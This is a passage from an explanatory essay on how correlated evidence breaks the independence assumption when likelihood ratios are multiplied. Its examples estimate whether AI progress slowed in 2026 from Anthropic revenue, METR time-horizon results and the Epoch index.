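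Multiplying the ratios also requires independence, which means that learning about Anthropic's revenue must not change how likely the METR result seems to an observer who already knew whether progress had slowed. This assumption can fail, since the revenue could make the METR result seem either more or less likely.

Suppose that weak quarters usually happen when developers hold back their best models. Publicly available models would then tend to improve slowly in those quarters, even if research was going well. Given the weak quarter, the chance that the public time horizon keeps doubling might be 50% rather than 80% if progress had not slowed, and 15% if it had. The ratio for the technical evidence is then 15/50, or 0.3, and the final probability that progress has slowed is about 10%.

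Competition has the opposite effect. A strong new model from OpenAI can both extend the longest time horizon and take customers from Anthropic, so a good METR result is more likely when Anthropic has a weak quarter. If the chance of that result without a slowdown rises from 80% to 90% and the 16% stays the same, the final probability is about 6%. This version fits the summer of 2026 better, since Mowshowitz attributed much of Anthropic's slowdown to stronger rivals, and OpenAI made one of the models with a horizon of about a working week.

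The error could be much larger when the observer adds a second technical measure. If the Epoch index had also kept rising at its usual pace, the observer might assign it another ratio of 0.2 and conclude that the chance of a slowdown was only 1.4%. But the index and the time horizon test many of the same models on similar skills, and training on benchmark-like tasks can raise both. Once the observer knows that the time horizon has kept doubling, a rising index is likely whether or not progress has slowed. Its ratio should then be close to 1, which would leave the probability near 7%.
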